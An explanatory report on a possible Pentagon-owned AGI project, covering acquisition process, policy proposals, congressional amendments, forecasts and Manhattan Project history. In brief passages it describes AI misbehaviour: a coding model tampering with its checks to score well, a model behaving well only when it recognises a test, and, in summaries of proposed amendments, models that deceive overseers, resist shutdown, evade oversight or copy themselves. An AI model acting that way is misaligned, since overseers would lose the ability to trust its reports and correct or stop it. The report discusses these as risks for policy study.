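# The Defense Department as the Home of a US AGI Project

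## What Pentagon ownership of an AGI project would mean

Several proposals since 2024 would have the United States government build artificial general intelligence itself, and some of them name the Defense Department as the owner. This section considers how such a project would differ from one owned by a civilian agency, such as the Department of Energy, or by the private companies that lead the field today. Much of the difference would come from how the department ordinarily works. It has its own way of deciding what it needs and paying for it. Its commanders have urgent demands, its testers have rules about when a system is ready, and its managers would have to decide how many people and machines to give the researchers working to keep the system under control. The American military has run large technical projects since before the atomic bomb, and they offer some guidance, although none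 closely resembles this one.

### AGI, alignment and frontier models

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is commonly defined as AI that matches or exceeds human experts across most intellectual work, but people who write about government projects use different thresholds. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028. He had in mind a system that could make ten years of human progress on AI algorithms in less than one year. His threshold depends on how much a system speeds up AI development, so a system could arguably meet it and still be worse than human experts in other fields, such as law.

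Congress has so far avoided defining AGI. In its annual defense policy act for fiscal 2026, it ordered the Pentagon to set up a committee to plan for AI systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". The provision, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), defines "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI, so the committee's members will have to decide for themselves what the term covers. An earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), put AGI in the committee's name, but the enacted version calls it the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee.

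Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. As of December 2026, private companies build them, and the strongest publicly available ones come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching it. This is difficult because developers train a model's behavior instead of writing it line by line. They run the model on an enormous number of examples and tasks, score the results, and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The score is only a stand-in for what they want. If they reward a coding model whenever its program passes a set of checks, it may learn to write good programs or to tamper with the checks, and both get the same score.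 Alignment researchers try to tell these two outcomes apart and to train for the first. Their work takes computing power and skilled people that the project could otherwise use to make the model more capable. A bad result may also be a reason to halt training and find out what went wrong, which takes time and requires someone with the authority to order the halt.

### Two powers that make an owner

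An AGI project would be Pentagon-owned, or Department-led, if the Defense Department held two powers. It would decide whether and when the model's training starts and stops, and it would acquire the finished model, so that it could decide whether and how to use it. This definition adapts a test of government leadership from *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, by Anderson-Samways and Delaney. They ran a forecasting workshop in 2025 and needed a test that forecasters could apply.

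A project can count as Pentagon-owned even if officials don't choose the training data or the technical settings. The company that did the work may keep a copy of the model, but the government must be able to use its own copy as it sees fit. It doesn't matter who employs the researchers, so some very different arrangements qualify.

If the Pentagon owned an AGI project, it could order the work to stop and would hold the finished model, whether a single contractor, a consortium, or a government laboratory ran the project. A single contractor would train the model in its own data center with its own engineers. The contract would require the company to start and stop work on a Pentagon official's orders and to deliver the model's weights at the end. In a consortium, rival companies might lend researchers and chips to a joint program, and a board under the deputy secretary of defense would approve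 each training run. The model would stay on a military network after the program ended. In a government laboratory, federal employees would train the model on machines the department owns, much as scientists at the Naval Research Laboratory work now.

Anderson-Samways and Delaney also describe two arrangements that fall just short of government leadership. In the first, the White House receives a daily report on a company's training run and could force a halt, but the President never intervenes, the company releases its model as it likes, and the government acquires nothing. In the second, a law requires companies to hand over a copy of any model with militarily important abilities, but no official has a say during training. A combination of the two could count as government leadership.

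The Pentagon's present use of AI is even further from ownership. Its AI office, CDAO, launched a site called GenAI.mil, where military, civilian and contract employees can use generative AI tools certified for sensitive unclassified information. The department is a large customer of the private companies behind those tools, which train the models on their own schedules and keep the weights.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a scenario in which the government has gathered AGI development into a single project under its direct control. The paper suggests that the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President direct private industry for national defense, may give the government the legal authority to do this, so companies might not have to agree.

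Of the two powers, the power to stop or restart a training run bears more directly on alignment. An official who holds it can act on a warning from the alignment researchers by stopping the run, or overrule them by restarting it. Under the contractor arrangement, the people who understand the warning work for the company, and the official who must act on it may be unable to judge it. A government laboratory would bring researchers and officials closer together if the department could hire the researchers, which is doubtful at current salaries.

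### The department and its parts

The Secretary of Defense, a civilian appointed by the President and confirmed by the Senate, runs the department, and a deputy secretary manages it day to day. Several under secretaries below them are each responsible for a particular area. The Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment oversees the buying and upkeep of weapons. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, currently Emil Michael, oversees science and new technology and is also the department's chief technology officer. The comptroller, also an under secretary, prepares the budget.

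The military services (the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force) recruit, train and equip forces, and the combatant commands use those forces to fight wars. Indo-Pacific Command covers the Pacific, for example, and Cyber Command covers computer networks. Their commanders answer to the President through the Secretary. This division shapes what the department buys. The services control most of the purchasing money and plan over decades, whereas a combatant commander has little money to develop anything and wants something that works before the next crisis. Mission pressure is the influence of such immediate needs on what a research or development office works on. The defense agencies each do one job for the whole department, such as supplying fuel or building missile defenses.

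The membership of the new steering committee gives some idea of whom the department would gather to discuss AGI. The deputy secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-ranking officer in the armed forces, chair it jointly. Congress also gave seats to the second-in-command of each service, the under secretaries for acquisition, research and intelligence, the comptroller and the head of the AI office. It did not name a combatant commander or the official in charge of independent testing, although the Secretary may add others. Congress told the committee to analyze, forecast and write policy, and to report back by January 31, 2027, but gave it no authority to build anything.

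If the department did build AGI, it could plausibly house the project in one of three places. One is DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds high-risk research at universities and companies. Its AI Forge program (DARPA, 2026) brings universities and frontier AI companies together to work on security problems that lack an immediate commercial payoff. DARPA runs the program with two civilian partners, the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

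The Chief Digital and AI Office buys AI tools, such as Palantir's Maven Smart System for command and battlefield awareness, and spreads them across the department. The office has been under Research and Engineering only since August 2025, when the deputy secretary moved it there to drive AI adoption, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025).

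Congress or the Secretary would set up a new entity solely for the AGI project, with its own budget, hiring rules and chain of command. It would start without an existing office's habits, but also without its staff.

The first two options, DARPA and the AI office, would both put the project under Michael. The Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW's Innovation Ecosystem* sets out a reorganization that places both in a group of organizations he leads. Choosing between them would therefore change the project's staff and working culture but not its boss. Only a new entity could easily report to someone else, such as the Secretary.

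### Department of War, Super Intelligence Office

The department and its AI office have both recently taken new names. On September 5, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14347, printed in the Federal Register as *Restoring the United States Department of War* (2025), which revived a name dating from 1789. The White House, in *President Donald J. Trump Restores the United States Department of War* (2025), described it as a "secondary title" for correspondence, public statements, ceremonies and non-statutory documents. The legal name is unchanged. The House Republican Policy Committee wrote in a memo on the order that references to the Department of Defense in statute remain binding until Congress changes them.

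Congress may write the Defense Department's new name, the Department of War, into law. The House voted for the change on July 22, 2026, as part of a defense policy bill, the Associated Press reported in *House votes for Department of War renaming* (2026). The vote was 216 to 212, according to EconoTimes' *Sean Parnell Urges Congress to Put 'Department of War' Name Into Law* (2026). A Senate committee has its own, narrower version. In late November, Congress had still not enacted the new name.

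The second renaming is easier to misread. On September 29, the White House announced an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government use (*President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The Pentagon accordingly renamed its Chief Digital and AI Office the Super Intelligence Office on November 13. Researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that surpass human-level general intelligence, but Vincent (2026) points out in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the change of term marks no new technical milestone. Some experts cited in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) find the new term more aspirational than accurate. The Pentagon's announcement, carried by Newsroom America as *Department of War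 Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), contains no plan to train a frontier model. It promises that existing programs will continue and describes the office's job as getting tools to troops quickly and in quantity.

### From requirement to fielding

Acquisition is the Pentagon's process for deciding what it needs, paying for it, contracting for it and fielding it. A hypothetical system called Tidewatch shows the steps. Suppose the staff of Indo-Pacific Command cannot keep up with the shipping in a busy strait, where thousands of vessels pass and an occasional fishing boat is there for some other purpose. They ask for Tidewatch, software that would read radar and satellite feeds and pick out the ships worth a closer look.

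The Navy, which would buy the software, turns this into a requirement, a written statement of what the system must do. The department uses the requirement to buy and test the system. Tidewatch must flag nine in ten suspicious vessels within ten minutes, raise no more than twenty false alarms a day, and keep working when a ship loses its satellite link. Officers may argue over such figures for months, with good reason, because a contractor has little incentive to build what the requirement omits.

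The next step is funding. The Navy puts Tidewatch in its budget request, the comptroller's staff weigh it against everything else, and the President sends the whole request to Congress. Congress passes an authorization act, which sets policy, and an appropriations act, which provides the money. If all goes well, Tidewatch now has its own budget line, perhaps two years after somebody first asked for it. Congress provides the money for specific purposes, so the Navy cannot freely spend research funds on buying finished copies. A system with an approved requirement and steady funding is called a program of record. Offices want that status because the money tends to come back every year, and in 2026, as Vincent reports, the department's leaders directed that Maven should get it.

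A program manager, often a colonel or a Navy captain, takes charge of Tidewatch, and a contracting officer, who has the legal power to commit the government's money, signs a contract with a company. If the contract has a fixed price, the company bears the loss when the work costs more than it expected. For work that nobody can price in advance, probably including the training of a frontier model, the government can use a cost-reimbursement contract, under which it pays the allowable costs and usually a fee. The department can also use an "other transaction", an agreement outside most normal procurement rules, which it often chooses for prototypes and for companies that have never sold to the military.

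The company and the program office first test whether the software meets the required figures. Ordinary users then try it under realistic conditions, which is called an operational test. Sailors run Tidewatch at sea in bad weather while another crew plays the enemy and jams the signals. Software that caught 92 percent of suspicious ships in the laboratory might catch 60 percent at sea, because smugglers switch off their transponders and a tired watch officer has muted the alarm. An independent Pentagon office oversees operational tests for major programs. If the results are good enough, the Navy fields the system, which means installing it across the fleet, training the crews and paying somebody to maintain it.

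The order of the steps can change. A worried commander might persuade the Navy to install Tidewatch on twenty ships before the sea trial. Producing or fielding a system before its development and testing are finished is called concurrency. It saves time if the software works, but if it doesn't, the Navy has to fix it on twenty ships whose crews have already learned to rely on it.

An AGI project would fit this sequence awkwardly. Nobody can specify in advance everything a frontier model will be able to do, since its developers discover much of that after training. A requirement could set minimum scores in mathematics or code. It is much harder to write a requirement that the model behave as intended when unobserved, because a model that recognizes a test may behave well only during the test. Yet if the drafters leave alignment out, the researchers responsible for it cannot cite the requirement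 when they ask for computing time or a delay. Fielding is the slow last step for a ship or a missile, but it could take hours for a model that only needs to be copied to another military network. A commander who hears that the model exists will have strong reason to ask for it before the operational test.

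## Proposals for a project led by the Defense Department, 2024 to 2026

None of the main proposals for a government AGI project has led to a requirement or a line in the budget. They are an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a recommendation from a commission that advises Congress on China, and a few legislative texts, only one of which is law. Aschenbrenner expects the government to build AGI, and the commission urges it to. Members of Congress have been more cautious. Two of them wanted the Pentagon to study a project that it would lead, but none of the legislative texts would start one.

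### Aschenbrenner's case for a government project

Aschenbrenner makes his case in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his long June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, and begins with military power. He argues that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, could design new weapons and speed up research so much that a lead of a few months might decide a war. He thinks it would probably make the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s. He therefore expects that no government would leave the technology to startups once it understood what they were building. This is mainly a prediction about how frightened officials will behave, but he also argues that they would be right.

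Aschenbrenner's main argument for a government project is the risk of theft. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, and he doubts that any private company could keep its weights and research secrets safe if Chinese intelligence made stealing them its top priority. Protecting them would require extreme vetting of researchers, constant monitoring, work inside rooms built for classified information, and physical defense of the data centers. He considers the risk of theft enough to justify a government project, because American safety precautions would do little good if another country ran a stolen copy without them.

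He also worries that a chief executive in sole command of a superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. The armed forces could already do that, but centuries-old laws, courts and habits, such as generals refusing illegal orders, restrain them. He writes that the AI companies' special governance arrangements collapsed the first time anyone tested them, presumably referring to November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and took him back within days.

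Aschenbrenner argues that a serious chain of command would be better placed than a startup to decide what to do in an alignment crisis. Competing companies may each neglect safety for fear that the others will, and they would have to coordinate before any of them could slow down without falling behind. Regulation, he fears, would be too slow for a year in which the situation changed every week. He imagines a project whose alignment measurements have become ambiguous. Nothing is plainly wrong, but there are signs that the next model might go awry, and a three-month delay would give the researchers time to find out. Then intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He does not say what the project's leaders should do in that situation.

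His example raises more problems for military ownership than he acknowledges. Defense officials read intelligence about China every day and have large staffs to assess it. The warning about the next model would come from a small group of researchers who probably couldn't say how likely a failure was. Officials would give the intelligence more weight than the warning, and they would face extreme mission pressure to continue. A company's chief executive would fear being overtaken by an American rival as well as by China, and a single national project would at least remove the first fear. But it would also leave the decision about whether to continue to one official, with no other American developer that might choose to wait.

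Aschenbrenner expects the government to work with the AI labs much as the Pentagon works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and he does not think the researchers need to become government employees. The arrangement might be a joint venture in which the labs merge more or less voluntarily, cloud companies supply the machines, and Congress spends trillions on chips and power. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Once the danger had passed, the companies would return to civilian products, much as Boeing drew on its military bombers to build the 707 airliner.

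The contract would determine whether such a venture counted as Department-led. When Boeing builds a bomber, the Air Force can cancel the program and takes delivery of the aircraft. These powers are roughly equivalent to stopping training and holding the finished model. But AI researchers would constantly use the latest model to develop the next one, while Boeing's engineers don't need working bombers to design a new one. Aschenbrenner concedes in a footnote that his plan has no precedent among weapons of mass destruction. Private firms make components for nuclear weapons, but the government never lets them possess an assembled one.

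He is also "not confident" that a government project would handle the safety decisions competently. He calls Washington dysfunctional, expects it to act late and clumsily, and thinks hardly anyone has worked out how to organize such a project. He concludes that it is the least bad choice. A reader could accept his claims about theft and still reject the project, on the ground that an incompetent owner with secure weights is more dangerous than a competent owner whose weights are easier to steal.

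Aschenbrenner's political forecasts have so far done worse than his technical ones. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, reviewed his predictions in May 2026 and found most of those about technology and infrastructure correct or on track. But the labs had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions, and the government had not invoked the Defense Production Act for a project. Aschenbrenner expected the project in 2027 or 2028, so his central prediction has not yet failed.

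### A commission's call for a "Manhattan Project-like program"

Five months after the essay, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission took up the idea. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress created the commission in 2000 to report on how trade with China affects national security. It cannot start programs, but its twelve members approved the report unanimously and listed the AGI program among the ten most important of their 32 recommendations.

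The commission wants Congress to give the executive branch the authority and money for broad, multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also wants Congress to direct the secretary of defense to give a "DX rating" to items the AI industry needs. When the government rates an order, the supplier must fill it ahead of unrated orders, and DX is the higher of the two ratings. A chip factory that had promised its next batch to a cloud company would have to fill a DX order for the same chips first, even if other military customers were also waiting.

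The commission did not say which department should sign the contracts, so its recommendation is not strictly a proposal for a Pentagon-led project. The only task it gave the defense secretary was the rating, and the Energy Department could run the program and still benefit from that rating. The government would acquire the capability, but the commission did not specify who could stop a training run, and it made no provision for alignment research.

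The commissioners define AGI inconsistently. They first describe systems "as good as or better than" humans in all cognitive domains, then add that such systems would surpass the sharpest minds at every task. The second condition is much harder to meet, since a model as capable as a good lawyer, a good chemist and a good programmer would meet only the first.

The journalist who writes The Obsolete Newsletter immediately accused the commission of calling for a militarized race on "threadbare evidence". According to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, the commission judged that the United States led in building AI models, while China was pursuing many efforts of its own, some run by the state. That may justify concern, but it does not show that China has a crash program, which is what would make an American one urgent. The recommendation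 came from an advisory commission, not from Congress as The Decoder's headline suggests, and Congress has not acted on it.

### Four texts in Congress

Members of Congress who want the Pentagon to act on AGI usually try to add their proposals to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense policy bill. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, call it one of the few bills that Congress must pass every year, which makes it a convenient place for proposals that would not pass on their own.

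Representative John Moolenaar of Michigan, who chaired the House select committee on China, wrote the earliest text that mentions a project led by the Defense Department. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8* (2025) would have required the Secretary of Defense to set up an advanced AI initiative with ten duties. One duty was to find ways to keep dangerous AI out of adversaries' hands, which included assessing a "hypothetical centralized, highly secure" project led by the department. The assessment would cover the project's governance, chain of command, size, location, staff, funding, defenses against spies and emergency plans.

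Other duties in the same amendment dealt with alignment in some detail. The office in charge would review research on models that deceive their developers or only pretend to share their aims, judge how well the government could detect such behavior, and prepare for a crisis involving a system nobody controlled. Moolenaar did not connect this work to the project. The assessment of "chain of command" would presumably cover who could halt a training run, but the amendment did not require the assessors to ask how alignment researchers would fare inside the department or whether they would get enough computing power. Moolenaar treated the project as a response to theft, which is also Aschenbrenner's strongest reason for it.

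Representative Pat Harrigan of North Carolina revived the idea in June 2026, in somewhat bolder language. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) drops the word "hypothetical" and would have the department assess "the value of creating" such a project. His list of things to examine is almost the same as Moolenaar's, but leaves out governance structure. He also wanted the department to define several tiers of AGI for its procurement requirements, which would begin to address the difficulty of writing a requirement for a system whose abilities nobody knows in advance.

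Harrigan paid more attention to staff. At least half the technical people preparing for AGI would need graduate training in AI or a related field, or equivalent experience. The qualification standards would have to cover safety and alignment research. Staff would spend periods of at least 90 days at leading AI companies or laboratories, and Congress would get a yearly report comparing the department's pay with theirs. But he gave the whole assignment to the Chief Digital and AI Officer, who runs one of the three offices that could plausibly house the project. An office that might receive a large new program has some reason to say yes when asked whether the program would be valuable. Harrigan seems to have had his own doubts about the office, since he also wanted a report on its deficiencies.

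Congress enacted only the third text, which grew out of a bill by Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota. Section 1535 of the 2026 defense act set up the steering committee of senior officials that is due to report in January 2027. According to AGORA's copy of the provision, the committee must write a policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist, study where the technology and America's adversaries are heading, and work out how general-purpose AI would affect military operations. Its strategy must cover how people could override the AI and what money, staff and infrastructure the department would need. Congress treated the department as a customer for such systems. It wrote about evaluating, adopting and governing them, and did not ask the committee whether the department should build AGI.

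Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by June 30, 2026 that the department had set up the committee by the April 1 deadline or that the committee had met. The department doesn't have to announce either, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence that neither happened. Senator Jim Banks wrote to the Secretary in March to request a briefing on the plans. The law requires the committee to meet every three months, which allows for perhaps three or four meetings before its report is due, and provides no dedicated staff or budget. The analysts fear that the busy officials on the committee will delegate the work to subordinates who can produce a report but can't settle disagreements. The unclassified part of the report must be public, so its quality will be fairly easy to judge.

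Section 1533 of the 2026 act could matter more to a department-led project. It requires a team under the Chief Digital and AI Officer to develop a standard assessment for AI models by June 2027 and to assess the department's major AI systems by January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and systems still confined to research or testing are exempt. An AGI model in training, used by a few hundred researchers, would fall outside the mandatory assessment on both grounds. Basumallik and colleagues note that these exclusions arguably cover the frontier of the department's own AI work.

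*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), by Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, would have the Secretary review catastrophic risks from the department's own use and development of advanced AI, including systems that resist shutdown or evade oversight, and publish an unclassified summary. It would also forbid the department to spend money on certain systems, including any advanced model that the Secretary finds to pose an unacceptable risk to human control. That finding would follow a process with written criteria, a testing protocol and a chance for the developer to respond.

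A further, much broader ban would stop the department from developing or buying an advanced model that "could through reasonably foreseeable use or modification" deceive the people in charge of it, resist being shut down, or copy or substantially improve itself without human permission. Read literally, this might rule out a Department-led AGI project, because no developer can yet show that a highly capable model could never be modified to deceive. The amendment would apply to any model trained with more than 10²³ arithmetic operations, about a third of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. Foushee wrote exceptions for lawful cyber defense and foreign intelligence, but not for research on misaligned models, which sometimes involves making one on purpose.

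| Text | Who would be in charge | What it covers, and whether it defines AGI | First report due | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moolenaar, August 2025 | An office of the Secretary's choice | "Advanced AI", meaning AGI and other frontier systems, including those that match human experts in key skills; AGI itself undefined | 90 days after enactment | Apparently never became law |
| Section 1535, from Rounds's bill | A committee of senior officials | AGI and systems approaching it; undefined | January 31, 2027 | Law since December 2025; expires at the end of 2027 |
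| Harrigan, June 2026 | The Chief Digital and AI Officer, or a successor | AGI, defined as systems that match or exceed human experts across a wide variety of domains | 180 days after enactment | Not law |
| Foushee, June 2026 | The Secretary | Models above a computing threshold or certain benchmark scores; no mention of AGI | 180 days after enactment | Not law |

The choice of definition would change what the officials studied. A model that beat human experts at hacking and little else would meet the definition in Moolenaar's text but not Harrigan's, and it would fall far short of the commission's. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*, which reported on section 1535 in December 2025, had to use a definition from IBM.

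Moolenaar's assessment is not in section 1535, and it probably did not become law elsewhere, since Harrigan proposed it again. The House could vote only on amendments that its Rules Committee had selected, according to the committee's *House Report 119-255*. The committee set similar terms for the 2027 bill and let through more than 300 amendments, according to E&E News' *House blocks NDAA wind permitting amendments*. It is unclear whether Harrigan's or Foushee's was among them. The bill that the Armed Services Committee approved on June 4 included five other Harrigan amendments, according to Ripon Advance's *Harrigan nails down five amendments in committee-approved 2027 NDAA*, but he wrote the AGI amendment for the full House, and its text is dated June 16.

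The 2027 bill is unfinished. In mid-October it existed in two versions, one passed by the House and the other approved by the Senate Armed Services Committee. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares them.

The AI provisions that the two armed services committees wrote into the bill mostly concern AI the department will use. Basumallik and colleagues list rules for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, wider use of AI agents, competition among suppliers, and a new policy on autonomous weapons. The House committee would give the Pentagon a year to update the weapons policy and would require procedures for identifying the human commander responsible for each use of force. The Senate committee's rules are more detailed. Representative Ronny Jackson also sought a report on plans for a National Security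 and Defense Artificial Intelligence Institute, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 CITI EN BLOC 1*, a list of proposed amendments.

Either Moolenaar's or Harrigan's text would require an assessment of a Department-led project but would not authorize one, and the Pentagon could comply by reporting that the project was a bad idea. To start the project in the ordinary way, Congress would have to put someone in charge and then fund it in a separate appropriations act. The study would still matter because it would probably give Congress its first official estimate of the cost and staff required, and the office that wrote it would become the natural one to handle later questions.

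### Apollo instead of the Manhattan Project

The most direct reply to the commission came from Matt Chessen and Craig Martell, who had both worked on AI inside the government. Chessen is a former diplomat at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and Martell was the Pentagon's first Chief Digital and AI Officer. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) accept that a national AGI program may be necessary, but they want it to resemble the Apollo moon program, which was public and civilian, instead of the secret military project that built the atomic bomb. They estimate that each project cost about 0.4 percent of national output a year, or roughly $100 billion today, so cost is not why they prefer the Apollo model.

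They argue that secrecy would undermine public trust in the program, and that people don't adopt technology they distrust. By their count, nuclear power has caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years, yet its association with weapons and the fear of radiation dramatically slowed its spread. They also expect AGI to be a general-purpose technology rather than a "wonder weapon", and think the country that applies it most widely will gain the most. Their program would therefore pay for AI education, help for small businesses, new energy supplies and a national store of data, as well as technical approaches that companies neglect. It would also invest heavily in safety and security research.

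Aschenbrenner cites nuclear power as proof that a technology can begin as a secret weapon and still flourish in private hands. Chessen and Martell argue from the same history that the secret beginning does lasting harm. The record partly supports both views. Utilities built reactors quickly in the 1960s and 1970s, and then orders dried up. Accidents and rising costs had a good deal to do with the decline, and it is hard to say how much the technology's origin as a weapon contributed.

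Aschenbrenner has the stronger argument about theft. Chessen and Martell write that trying to lock up AGI knowledge will probably fail because the underlying methods have spread around the world since 2017. That argument is good for published ideas but weaker for the weights of a particular model, and they themselves expect models that cost as much as $100 billion to train to need protection from theft. They don't explain how an open program would keep out a foreign intelligence service. Perhaps it could publish its research and budget while guarding the weights, but each added restriction would make it less like Apollo.

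Both sides fear concentrated power but disagree about where it would be concentrated. Chessen and Martell say that secret, centralized development would put power in the hands of a few. Aschenbrenner argues, in effect, that a few unelected executives already hold it. His argument depends on Congress and the courts knowing what the project is doing, which secrecy makes harder. He seems aware of the problem, since he suggests Senate confirmation for the project's main officials and notes that even the vice president did not know about the atomic bomb.

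Chessen and Martell also warn that a military project could provoke the race with China that it was supposed to win, and that China might win that race because it is good at building power plants and data centers on a huge scale. Their warning would be stronger if their model were not Apollo, which was itself a race against the Soviet Union despite its civilian label. A peaceful description might make talks with China easier, but Chinese officials would presumably pay more attention to what the program could do.

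More important for the choice of owner, Aschenbrenner's argument does not show why the Pentagon should run the project. His reasons support a government project with strong security and a clear chain of command, which another agency could also provide. The Energy Department's laboratories design nuclear weapons and have kept secrets for decades. A project there could be both civilian and closed, a combination that neither side considers. To justify choosing the Pentagon, a supporter would have to show that it runs such projects better than other agencies, or that AGI is mainly a weapon. Chessen and Martell dispute that AGI is mainly a weapon. Martell was unusually well placed to judge how well the Pentagon runs such projects, but the article does not draw on his time there.

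### What eleven forecasters expected

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney's report on their 2025 workshop, gives numerical estimates for both questions. The three-hour online workshop included six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. The experts had worked at places such as the Defense Department, an Energy Department laboratory and the CIA. Each participant made an estimate alone, saw the others' estimates and reasons, looked at historical data, talked with the group, and estimated again.

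The participants assumed that someone in the United States would develop, by the end of 2035, an AI system that makes leading teams of AI researchers ten times faster at improving algorithms, and estimated the chance that a government-led project would build and acquire the first such system. The average estimate was 34 percent, with an average 90 percent interval of 11 to 61 percent. Policy experts averaged 40 percent and forecasters 28 percent. The participants considered a consortium of several laboratories the most likely form, at 14 percent, followed by a single contractor at 9 percent. They gave 4 percent each to a government laboratory and to nationalizing a company partway through, and 3 percent to forcing a company to do the work.

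They put the chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control a government-led project at 46 percent. Multiplying the two averages gives about a 16 percent chance that a military or intelligence project reaches AGI first. The chance for a Pentagon project would be somewhat smaller, since some intelligence agencies, such as the CIA, are not part of the Pentagon.

Four participants expected military control, reasoning that the government would build the system mainly for national security and so would probably give it to a national security agency. Three mentioned the Pentagon's large budget and bipartisan support. *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of its spending bill for that fiscal year, lists nearly $1.1 trillion for the department and the intelligence agencies. One participant pointed to the department's experience with advanced research, including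 DARPA's.

The reasons for civilian control were more varied, and each came from only one participant. The government might worry about how a military AGI project would be perceived. Foreign researchers, who make up a large part of the staff at leading companies, might not be allowed to join one. The Energy Department has more high-performance computers than the Defense Department and more experience running laboratories with private partners. A hurried project might need to go outside the normal chain of command. The first system to reach the threshold would probably not be a military one. Excluding foreign researchers would also leave the project with fewer alignment specialists to choose from.

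Three participants thought the threat from China might push the government to lead an AGI project. Four expected it to stay in a supporting role because it believes in markets or lacks expertise. Four thought the technology might arrive within several years, before a slow-moving government could organize a project, and three thought the government was more likely to acquire a system after a company had built it.

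Events in 2026 have mostly favored the doubters. When the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with industry in September, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The president then created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, is one of its four senior members, but the task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

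Estimates based on past inventions were higher than the participants' own. Anderson-Samways and Delaney had sorted 35 American inventions into five groups and counted how many came from government-led projects. The share was 78 percent for the most expensive projects, 57 percent for technologies with both helpful and harmful uses, and 23 percent for earlier advances in AI. A simple model that weighted the groups equally gave a 59 percent chance of a government-led project, and the same inventions implied a 77 percent chance of military or intelligence control. The participants saw the 59 percent figure, but the researchers calculated the 77 percent figure only after the workshop. Much of Aschenbrenner's disagreement with Chessen and Martell is about which group AGI belongs to.

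The panel was too small to give a precise estimate. If one of the eleven participants had raised an estimate by 33 points, the average would have risen by three. The researchers chose whom to invite, partly through their own networks, and 15 of the 26 people they asked did not take part. Several participants at first misread the question about military control, although they later corrected their answers. Few participants changed their minds during the discussion, so the final figure is close to the average of their initial estimates. The researchers also found only two studies suggesting that methods of this kind work over years or decades. The workshop is stronger evidence of disagreement among informed people than of a one-in-three chance. Forecasters on the site Metaculus, answering a similar question about "transformative AI", put the chance of a government project at 13 percent.

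## The Manhattan Project under the Army

The Manhattan Project, which some modern advocates take as their model, is the best evidence that the government could organize an AGI project in time, though several participants in that workshop doubted that it could move fast enough. In August 1942 the Army created a new organization with the single goal of building an atomic bomb, and three years later it had built two different kinds.

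### From a committee to the Corps of Engineers

Work on the bomb began slowly, under a small committee. In August 1939 Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible and that Germany seemed to be working on them. Roosevelt set up a committee of civilians and officers that October. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) describes the committee as badly run and short of money. In 1941 its chairman filed away a British report on how to build a bomb in about two years, and a physicist from the British program had to fly over to find out why nobody had replied. By Ord's count, the United States spent $15 million in the first three years and more than a hundred times as much in the next three.

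Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the civilian Office of Scientific Research and Development and reported directly to Roosevelt, got the work moving. In May 1942 his advisers were considering four ways to make the explosive material. Three would separate out the rare form of uranium that a bomb needs, and the fourth would make plutonium in a reactor. The advisers couldn't tell which was best, so they recommended pushing all four toward full production.

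The Army came in because the project had to build factories. According to *The Manhattan Project*, an official history (Gosling 2010), the need for security favored one of the armed forces, and the Corps of Engineers had the construction expertise. Bush negotiated the transfer himself. The Corps took over engineering, procurement and site selection, with $54 million, or about 60 percent of the proposed 1943 budget. The civilian scientists kept university research and pilot plants, with about $30 million. An Army officer would command the whole project.

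The first officer in charge, Colonel James Marshall, knew no nuclear physics and moved cautiously. He put off buying an excellent site in Tennessee that the scientists wanted immediately, and nobody had clear authority to settle such disagreements. On September 17 the Army placed Marshall under Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon. Within two days Groves had acted to obtain the site and secured a higher priority for materials. The organization was a month old and had the same goal under both men, so its newness alone did not make it fast. Norris, a biographer of Groves, calls him indispensable and thinks the project would at least have taken longer without him.

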